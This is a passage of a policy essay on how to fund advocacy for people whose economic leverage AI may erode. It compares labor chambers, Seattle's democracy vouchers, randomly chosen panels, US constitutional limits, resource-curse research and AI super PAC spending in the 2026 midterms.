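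The chamber combines services with representation. According to the Arbeiterkammer leaflet *Die arbeitenden Menschen verdienen eine starke Stimme*, it speaks for four million employees. In 2024 it gave 2.4 million consultations, represented people in 92,000 disputes in and out of court, and wrote 1,200 opinions on laws. AK Wien's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* lists labor law, employment policy, the protection of apprentices and social insurance among the chamber's responsibilities. The chamber also supports the unions in wage negotiations, according to Kontrast, a news site close to the Social Democrats.

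The chamber says it won €824 million for members in 2024, more than they paid in dues. AK Wien's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* reports €948 million for 2025. These are the chamber's own counts, and some members would have recovered their money without its help. By the chamber's 2024 figures, dues averaged less than €206 per member. Even at half that amount, the chamber would have several times as much money per person as an American fund that received 1 percent of the payout from Sanders's fund, or $3.5 billion a year.

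About two-fifths of eligible workers vote. *AK Wahl Wien 2024* (Hofinger and Laumer, 2024) puts turnout in Vienna at 38.6 percent in 2014, 42.3 percent in 2019 and a projected 40.0 percent in 2024. The last two elections each drew about 308,000 votes, while the electorate grew by 40,000 between them. In the paper's survey, 77 percent of respondents trusted the chamber, so many people who do not vote seem content with it. In FORESIGHT's survey in Styria, *AK Steiermark Wahltagsbefragung 2024* (2024), only 32 percent of employees said they had voted or would, and the most common reason for not voting was a lack of interest.

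Turnout is no higher in similar bodies. In Luxembourg's employee chamber, it was 34.2 percent in 2024, according to the union LCGB (2024). In Austria's business chambers, it fell from 33.7 percent in 2020 to 26.5 percent in 2025, according to WKO, the business chamber itself.

Low turnout would make it cheaper for an AI company to help its preferred candidates. In Austria, though, factions tied to the political parties dominate the chamber elections. The Social Democratic unionists won 57.1 percent of the vote in 2024, the conservatives 16.6 percent, the far-right Freedom Party's list 12.3 percent and the Green lists 4.5 percent, according to Kontrast. In the parliamentary election that September, the Freedom Party came first with about 29 percent, and the Social Democrats got 21 percent.

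The chamber can therefore oppose a government with very different politics. But the parties that do badly in its elections have a reason to weaken it, and the Freedom Party has long attacked compulsory membership. An elected American board that leaned heavily toward one party would face the same danger whenever the other party controlled Congress.

Minorities get seats because the law quoted in JUSLINE's *§ 40 AKG Gesamtergebnis der Wahl* requires proportional representation by the d'Hondt method. This method divides each list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. Seats let a small faction speak and see the accounts, but a group with 57 percent of the votes in an assembly can pass the whole budget alone. Hawaii's elected trustees have a related problem, because most of the people who vote for them are not Native Hawaiian.

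The chamber's money also depends on wages. If AI cut the total wages subject to the levy by 30 percent, the chamber would lose 30 percent of its levy income just as more workers needed its lawyers. People who lose their jobs stay members only for a limited time, so prolonged mass unemployment would also shrink the electorate. An AI fund could copy the chamber's elections and services but would need to take its money from profits or shares.

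### Giving everyone a voucher: Seattle

Seattle lets residents decide individually which candidates for city office receive public money. In 2015 its voters approved a property tax to pay for "democracy vouchers", and the city first used them in 2017. Registered voters receive four $25 vouchers in the mail before each city election, and other eligible adults, including lawful permanent residents, can apply for them. People give the vouchers to candidates who have agreed to limits on fundraising and spending, and the candidates exchange them for cash.

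Few residents use them. About 3 percent did in 2017, 7 percent in 2019 and just under 8 percent in 2021, a mayoral election year. The share fell to about 5 percent in 2023.

Even so, the vouchers changed who pays for campaigns. In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Public Economics*, the economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's council elections with those in other cities and estimated that the program raised the number of donors by about 350 percent and total contributions by 53 percent. It also seems to have brought in more candidates and made incumbents easier to beat. The sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resembled the electorate more closely than cash donors did, though older, white and richer residents were still more likely to take part.

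In August 2025 Seattle's voters, who had all received vouchers, renewed the program's tax for ten years and raised it from $3 million to $4.5 million a year.

Representation vouchers would work the same way, except that people would assign them to organizations. Divided among about 265 million American adults, $3.5 billion is $13 each. If 7 percent used their vouchers, as in Seattle in 2019, they would assign only $245 million. The rules for unused vouchers would determine where the other $3.255 billion went.

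| Rule for unused vouchers | What would happen at 7% use |
|---|---|
| Add the money to the public's dividend | Groups get $245 million, and each American gets about $9.50 more |
| Divide it in proportion to the vouchers people used | 18.6 million people direct all $3.5 billion, or $189 each |
| Save it in an endowment for later grants | Each year's savings support about $130 million of spending a year, at a 4% rate |

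Under the dividend rule, politicians who disliked the groups could cut the groups' income by making the vouchers hard to use. For example, the form could arrive late or require a password that many people have forgotten.

Italy applies the proportional rule to part of its income tax. Taxpayers can direct 0.8 percent of the tax to the state or to one of several religious bodies, and the government divides the money of those who choose nothing according to the choices of those who do. In the mid-2010s Italy's court of auditors complained that the Catholic Church received about four-fifths of the money, though fewer than 40 percent of taxpayers had chosen it. If only 7 percent of people made a choice, the effect would be far stronger, and a well-known organization with a good mailing list could control hundreds of millions of dollars with the support of a tiny part of the public.

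The proportional rule would also give groups a reason to buy people's vouchers. Yelizarova recalls that after the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many needed cash and sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few people became enormously rich. Seattle bans the sale of its vouchers, and a national program would have to do the same. But if each used voucher brought in $189, a front group could offer someone a $20 gift card for theirs and keep the other $169.

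Saving the unused money would avoid most of these problems. Opponents would gain nothing right away if few people used their money, and an active minority would control only their own $13 each. Seattle also saves money for later elections when candidates do not claim it.

A national program might do worse than Seattle at getting people to take part. A Seattle resident has $100 to assign, and candidates come to the door to ask for it. A $13 national voucher would give people less reason to fill in a form. Americans can already check a box to direct $3 of their income tax to presidential campaigns at no cost to themselves, but the share who did so fell from nearly 29 percent around 1980 to under 5 percent by 2020. But unions, tenants' groups and churches, many of which are good at asking for support, would have a strong reason to ask people for their vouchers.

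The list of eligible groups would need limits as well. When Alaskans give away part of their dividends, public broadcasting and food banks receive much more than the ACLU's foundation. If vouchers could go to any charity, most of the money would probably pay for services rather than representation.

### A panel chosen by lot

Both elections and vouchers favor people who are already interested in politics. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, argue that decisions made by self-selected participants have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A process is legitimate, in their sense, if people accept it as fair and well considered even when they dislike the result. They prefer to put questions to a small group that resembles the whole population. Organizers draw names at random, balance the group by characteristics such as age and education, and let it question experts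 and interested parties before it decides.

Seger and colleagues point out that Meta has run such panels in many countries. But those panels advised on the company's policies, which is easier than dividing money.

In 2024, a panel of Austrian residents decided how to divide €25 million. Marlene Engelhorn, an heir to a chemical and pharmaceutical fortune, had announced in January that she would give the money away. Her team invited 10,000 randomly selected residents and chose 50 of those who replied, so that the group roughly matched the population. The members met over six weekends between March and June, heard from experts and were paid for their time. Engelhorn had no veto, but the rules barred the panel from giving money to political parties or profit-making businesses.

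The panel divided the money among 77 organizations, in grants of €40,000 to €1.6 million. The largest went to a nature conservation group, and many recipients provided housing, health care or other services. But the panel also funded groups that argue about economic policy, including Attac Austria, which campaigns for higher taxes on wealth. This suggests that ordinary people will fund advocacy when they have time to consider it, at least in a project whose founder had made wealth inequality its theme.

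Because panel members would serve only once, they could not hope for reelection, and an applicant could not promise them anything for the following year. That makes a panel hard to capture over time. The people who run it are a more likely target, since they choose the experts and decide which applications the members see. An AI company that funded the organizers could influence the result without speaking to a member.

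The size of the fund is another difficulty. Each member of the Austrian panel was responsible for half a million euros on average. If 50 Americans divided $3.5 billion, each would be responsible for $70 million, and lobbyists would try very hard to find out their names. The fund could instead run 140 panels of 50 people, each with $25 million to divide. This would require 7,000 members a year, which is manageable for a country that calls far more people for jury duty.

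### What the Constitution allows

American courts limit when the government can make people pay for speech they disagree with, so a fund could not simply copy the Austrian chamber. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that public employees who refuse to join a union cannot be forced to pay it a fee. The majority reasoned that bargaining with a government is political speech. A compulsory levy on wages for a chamber that comments on laws would very likely fail for the same reason.

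In *Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000), students at the University of Wisconsin objected that their compulsory activity fees supported political groups they opposed. The Supreme Court ruled that the university could charge the fees as long as it distributed the money without favoring any viewpoint. But it was troubled by a rule that let students vote to fund or defund a particular group, because a majority could use it to punish unpopular opinions.

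The government has much more freedom when the message is its own. *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned a fee of $1 per head of cattle that paid for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Some ranchers objected to paying, but they lost because Congress and the Department of Agriculture controlled the advertisements, which made them government speech. Four years earlier, the court had struck down a similar fee on mushroom growers without considering the government-speech argument.

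A levy on AI companies that paid for campaigns against them would be safest under *Johanns* if officials controlled every campaign, but then the advocacy groups running the campaigns would no longer be independent. Under *Southworth*, the groups could say what they liked, but an elected board or a panel could not reject applicants for their views, so a group that wanted weaker rules for AI would have as good a claim to the money as one that wanted stricter rules.

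Vouchers fit these rulings best because officials do not choose among opinions. Two Seattle property owners argued that the tax that funds the city's vouchers forced them to pay for candidates they opposed. Washington's Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Elster v. City of Seattle* (2019) because residents decided who got the money and the city favored no viewpoint.

Taxpayers generally cannot object to what the government says or supports with general revenue, so using the payout from a public fund's investments should be legally safer than imposing a special levy on AI companies to fund their critics. But a public program that supports many private speakers usually still has to be neutral between their views. It could probably exclude groups for taking money from AI companies, but not for agreeing with them.

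A Windfall Clause would avoid nearly all of these problems, because the company would have agreed to pay and a private distributor is not bound by the First Amendment. The distributor could openly favor the companies' critics, if a company ever agreed to those terms.

A fund that a company has to pay into can pay critics to print and mail their arguments, but the government usually cannot require the company to deliver them. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make Pacific Gas and Electric include in its billing envelopes a newsletter from The Utility Reform Network, the consumer group that later won compensation in the wildfire case.

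### Dividing the choice

Each method has a different weakness.

| Who decides | Likeliest route to capture | How many people take part | Position of a small minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Whoever appoints them | Almost nobody | Depends on the experts |
| Trustees for everyone | A buyout or a lenient monitor | People may sue, but few would | An equal payment, with no voice of its own |
| A board shared with companies | Companies and governments voting together | Voters choose some members | Easily outvoted |
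| An elected board | Parties, or candidates with company money | About 27% to 42% in the chambers above | Some seats, but no control of the budget |
| Voucher holders | Front groups and bought vouchers | About 3% to 8% in Seattle | Money in proportion to its numbers |
| Random panels | The organizers | Very few, but for several days each | Often absent from the panel |

Take the earlier example of a policy that costs one million workers $50,000 each while everyone else gains $29. On an elected board, the workers could lose every vote. If they all used their vouchers, they would have $13 million a year, enough for a serious organization. If 7 percent used them, they would have about $925,000, enough for only a few lawyers and organizers. A random panel of 50 adults would include none of the workers about 83 percent of the time, so they would have to persuade strangers. That may be easier than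 it sounds, because panel members would hear from the workers directly and would have only $29 each to lose.

Vouchers and panels would therefore work better together than separately. People could assign their vouchers to any eligible group, and money from unused vouchers could go into an endowment. Panels could then spend the endowment's income on groups whose members are too few, too poor or too scattered to collect many vouchers. To satisfy *Southworth*, the panels would have to judge applicants by need and competence rather than opinion. An elected board could run the system and set the eligibility rules without choosing recipients, and a contract plaintiff could sue if the board tried to choose them.

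This arrangement would start slowly, with groups sharing $245 million in the first year and about $375 million in the second at 7 percent use. After ten years, the savings would reach about $32.5 billion if investment returns covered the panels' spending, enough to support $1.3 billion a year. Congress might try to take this money, since it would mostly pay for people to lobby its members. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its fund, and this endowment would need at least a trust that Congress could not empty with an ordinary spending bill.

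## Whether funded advocacy can protect people who have lost economic leverage

An endowment that Congress cannot empty could pay advocates for decades, but it would not oblige anyone to listen to them. Unions and consumer groups represent people who can strike or stop buying. If AI did most of the work, advocates would represent people whose labor nobody needed and who paid little tax. Two works from 2025 give the best reasons to think that governments and companies would then ignore them.

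### The argument from lost leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because of elections, but that the state's less visible dependence on its citizens may matter more. States need citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order.

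AI could remove governments' need for their people's taxes and labor. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, machines could do much of the policing, and software could do the work of officials. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power, because companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors and governments would adopt AI to keep up with other countries. Elections could continue, but politicians might come to depend on AI systems to draft, carry out and even explain laws.

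In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten an organization's hold on power. If AI replaced most workers, the money would stop. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that never expected to tax the pupils' wages would have less reason to pay for schools. Competition would also make generosity harder, because a country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone could fall behind one that did not.

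Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from people's work. A strike that cut those taxes by a tenth would lose the government more than 8 percent of its revenue, but only 1 percent if those taxes supplied just a tenth of the total.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. By this measure, the United States still depends heavily on its workers.

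Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people came to live on AI wealth distributed by the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them. This counts against AI dividend funds too. A worker who opposes the government still gets wages from someone else, but a person who lives on a public dividend depends on the state for income, as does an advocacy group that lives on the same fund.

People without jobs can still threaten a politician's hold on power, because their votes count the same as anyone else's. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the outcome they fear. The disagreement is about whether elections would still constrain a government that needed nothing from its people except their votes. The closest evidence comes from governments that get most of their revenue from oil.

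### Oil money and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, so people have less reason to demand a say. These governments can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth does little to move people into the schools and industrial jobs where they might learn to organize. Ross's later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

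Haber and Menaldo (2009) objected that comparing different countries at one time is a poor way to find causes. A government may depend on oil because it was already too weak to build an economy it could tax. They therefore assembled long historical records to test whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on its resources. Their 2011 version covers 168 countries, with some records going back to 1800, and also compares resource-rich countries with others in the same region. They found no sign that growing dependence undermined democracy or held back transitions to it.

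Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2012). In the version published in 2014, they accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced curse from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. In 2017 Lall filled the gaps in many countries' records with repeated statistical estimates, and the results supported Andersen and Ross.

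Either side can cite Venezuela. It became a democracy in 1958, after decades as a major oil exporter, but it nationalized its oil in 1976 and lost its democracy in this century.

On balance, Ross seems to be right about recent decades, but his strongest finding is that oil helps dictatorships survive, which does not show that oil destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, which built its institutions before it found oil, is the usual example. Timor-Leste, a less familiar one, pays for most of its budget from a petroleum fund and still holds competitive elections that change who governs.

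Oil-rich dictatorships also differ greatly in how their people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine discuss, think rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stop a revolt early.

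Oil seems to have become more harmful in the 1970s, once rulers controlled the profits, so a public fund that moves AI profits from companies to a government could make things worse where elections and courts are weak. The risk would be smaller if politicians could not spend the money freely.

AI could still weaken people's leverage more than oil does. An oil state needs human soldiers, clerks and doctors, and AI might replace many of them. No rich democracy has yet gone from getting most of its revenue from taxes on workers to getting most of it from another source.

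### What lobbying and public opinion change

Even if elections keep their force, advocates would still have to win arguments against companies with far more money. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington from the last years of the Clinton administration into George W. Bush's first term. They found the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they had recently worked on, then interviewed the main people on each side.

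Money predicted the outcomes surprisingly poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying won about 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won about half the time. But the side with more high-level government officials working for its position won 78 percent of the time, though the researchers could make this comparison on fewer issues.

In about six cases out of ten, policy had not changed after four years. A group that wants a new law has to get it through committees, both houses of Congress and the White House, and its opponents need to block it at only one of those stages.

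Money may still matter despite these results. Rich companies often oppose each other, and poor groups often share a side with rich ones, so a side's total budget is a crude measure of its strength. Money may also have helped win the earlier fights that shaped existing laws. Because the researchers started with lobbyists, they missed problems that nobody had hired a lobbyist to raise. A fund for organized representation could put such problems on the agenda, but doubling its budget would probably not double its victories. The earlier example, in which $10 million of campaigning moved a policy's chances by 50 percentage points, greatly overstates money's power in most real fights.

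Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for the views of people near the top tenth of incomes and of 43 powerful interest groups. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. When a fifth of affluent people favored a change, it happened about 18 percent of the time, and when four-fifths did, it happened about 45 percent of the time.

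Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the statistical model could miss the influence of average citizens.

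Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only when richer people agree have little power of their own. With AI, that agreement might not last. A software engineer and a warehouse worker may both want good roads and low inflation, but the owner of an AI company and the clerk it replaces may want very different laws on layoffs. The data also come from years when nearly all working-age voters had some economic leverage, and may therefore overstate how well people would do without it.

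Funding advocacy organizations would not automatically protect people who have lost economic leverage. Gilens and Page estimated that mass-membership groups, such as unions and AARP, had a little over half as much influence as business groups. But the mass-membership groups' positions matched the views of average citizens only slightly, so a fund would need to check that its recipients speak for their members.

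### The welfare rights movement

Mothers on welfare in the 1960s had about as little economic leverage as any group of American voters. Most had no job and so could not strike, and they paid little income tax. In 1966 George Wiley, who had helped lead the Congress of Racial Equality, began uniting local groups of these mothers. The groups formed the National Welfare Rights Organization the next year, and by 1969 it had about 22,000 dues-paying families.

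Welfare rules allowed extra grants for winter coats, beds and other necessities, but officials seldom mentioned them. Local groups handed out checklists and took crowds of mothers to welfare offices to claim the money, often refusing to leave without it. The grants were a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because people joined to get help with their claims. New York, the movement's largest base, replaced most of these grants with a flat payment in 1968, and the groups there soon lost members.

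Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, two scholars who had advised Wiley, argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win through disruption rather than organization. The number of families on the main welfare program rose from 745,000 in 1960 to about 3 million in 1972. Piven and Cloward credit this mainly to riots, protests and a flood of individual claims. They think the movement's leaders wasted their best years on dues, conventions and lobbying, and grew more cautious as they gained access to officials and grants, including a federal contract worth more than $400,000.

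Court rulings, looser federal rules and a growing number of single mothers also added to the welfare rolls, and researchers disagree about how much the unrest contributed. Disruption and organization can also reinforce each other. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups that began between 1800 and 1945. Those with formal, centralized organizations succeeded more often, and so did those that used disruptive tactics.

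The organization had much less success with Congress. In 1969 President Nixon proposed to guarantee a family of four $1,600 a year. The organization wanted $5,500 and opposed the plan, partly because many of its members already received more than $1,600. Conservatives opposed the plan for other reasons, and the Senate did not pass it.

The welfare rights movement's most lasting gains came from lawyers, many of whom worked for legal aid offices with government or foundation money. Between 1968 and 1970, they persuaded the Supreme Court to stop states from denying aid to children because their mother was seeing a man, or to families because they had recently moved. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the court ruled that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare. The National Welfare Rights Organization went bankrupt and closed in 1975, but courts still cite *Goldberg* to protect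 people who receive public benefits.

The right to a hearing did not secure the benefits themselves, because courts could not make Congress keep paying for them. In 1970 the Supreme Court refused to make states pay families enough to meet their needs, and in 1996 Congress replaced the welfare program with fixed grants to the states. That year, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid, but by 2020 only 21 did.

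### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterm elections tested how far AI companies' money could move voters who still had jobs. Most of the AI money came through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate it with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

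NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Stan reports a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, which covers only House and Senate races.

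Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs had a similar record, winning all 74 races in which their candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Public First took more risks, putting its money into closer races in the early primaries, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

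The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a critic without gaining an obvious ally. The group may have frightened other candidates, but it also provoked a backlash. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

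In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that she lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws, but several Republicans it supported lost.

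Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those measures also suggest that residents have leverage that does not depend on their jobs, because AI companies need land, water and electricity, which residents can sometimes deny them. But Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, so the results do not isolate the effect of AI.

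Public First isn't a good model of independent representation. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* That was half of the $80 million the nonprofit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but by covering other costs, the gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. A group that gets half its income from one AI company also has a reason to avoid angering that company, and the public has no vote on who runs the group.

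Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, has a broader base that includes union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost, and $300,000 supporting the challenger who beat one of them, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two races are too few to judge its effectiveness.

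Winning seats is also easier than passing laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, but it also says Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws. Gridlock can help Leading the Future block a federal safety law, but it also protects the laws California, New York and Colorado have already passed.

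### Protections that could outlast leverage

The optimistic reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep power even after losing the economic leverage they would need to win it. Most American retirees do not work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Disabled Americans, many of whom could not find jobs, also won important rights. In April 1977 more than 100 of them occupied a federal office in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination in federally funded programs. Congress applied similar rules to most private employers and businesses in 1990.

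Retirees and disabled people had help from people whom politicians still needed, such as working relatives and unions. If nearly everyone lost their economic leverage at once, no such allies would be left. But those who had lost it would make up nearly the whole electorate, which retirees and disabled people never did.

Ownership could help too, because a shareholder does not have to work to collect dividends or vote. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth and still lost power to industrialists as the economy changed. A public fund that held only today's AI companies could lose its importance the same way. It would be safer if it also had a claim on new companies, and voting rights that a government could not quietly sell.

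Courts protect rights only while officials obey their rulings, and elections protect people only while votes are counted honestly and the winners can control the government. Evidence from oil states suggests that these institutions have a good chance of surviving if they are strong before the money arrives. It gives little reason to think that people could build them afterward, when rulers would have the money and less need for public consent.

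Existing law has an advantage in Washington, but it still needs defenders. If opponents tried to repeal a worker protection every four years, with a 20 percent chance of success each time, the protection would have about a 33 percent chance of lasting 20 years. If a permanent organization cut the opponents' chance to 10 percent per attempt, the protection would have about a 59 percent chance of lasting that long. Advocacy money could therefore be very useful to people who had lost their leverage, as long as they had won protections worth defending while they still had it.

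*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues for passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a successful tax would make governments depend more on AI companies and less on workers. Lawmakers would therefore need to secure voting rights, access to the courts and independent money for advocates when they pass the tax, while they still need workers' taxes.

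A Windfall Clause would probably pay most of its money too late for advocacy to protect people who lose their economic leverage. A union or tenants' group could probably do more with a modest budget now, while its members can still strike and politicians still need their taxes, than with a much larger one after the windfall.
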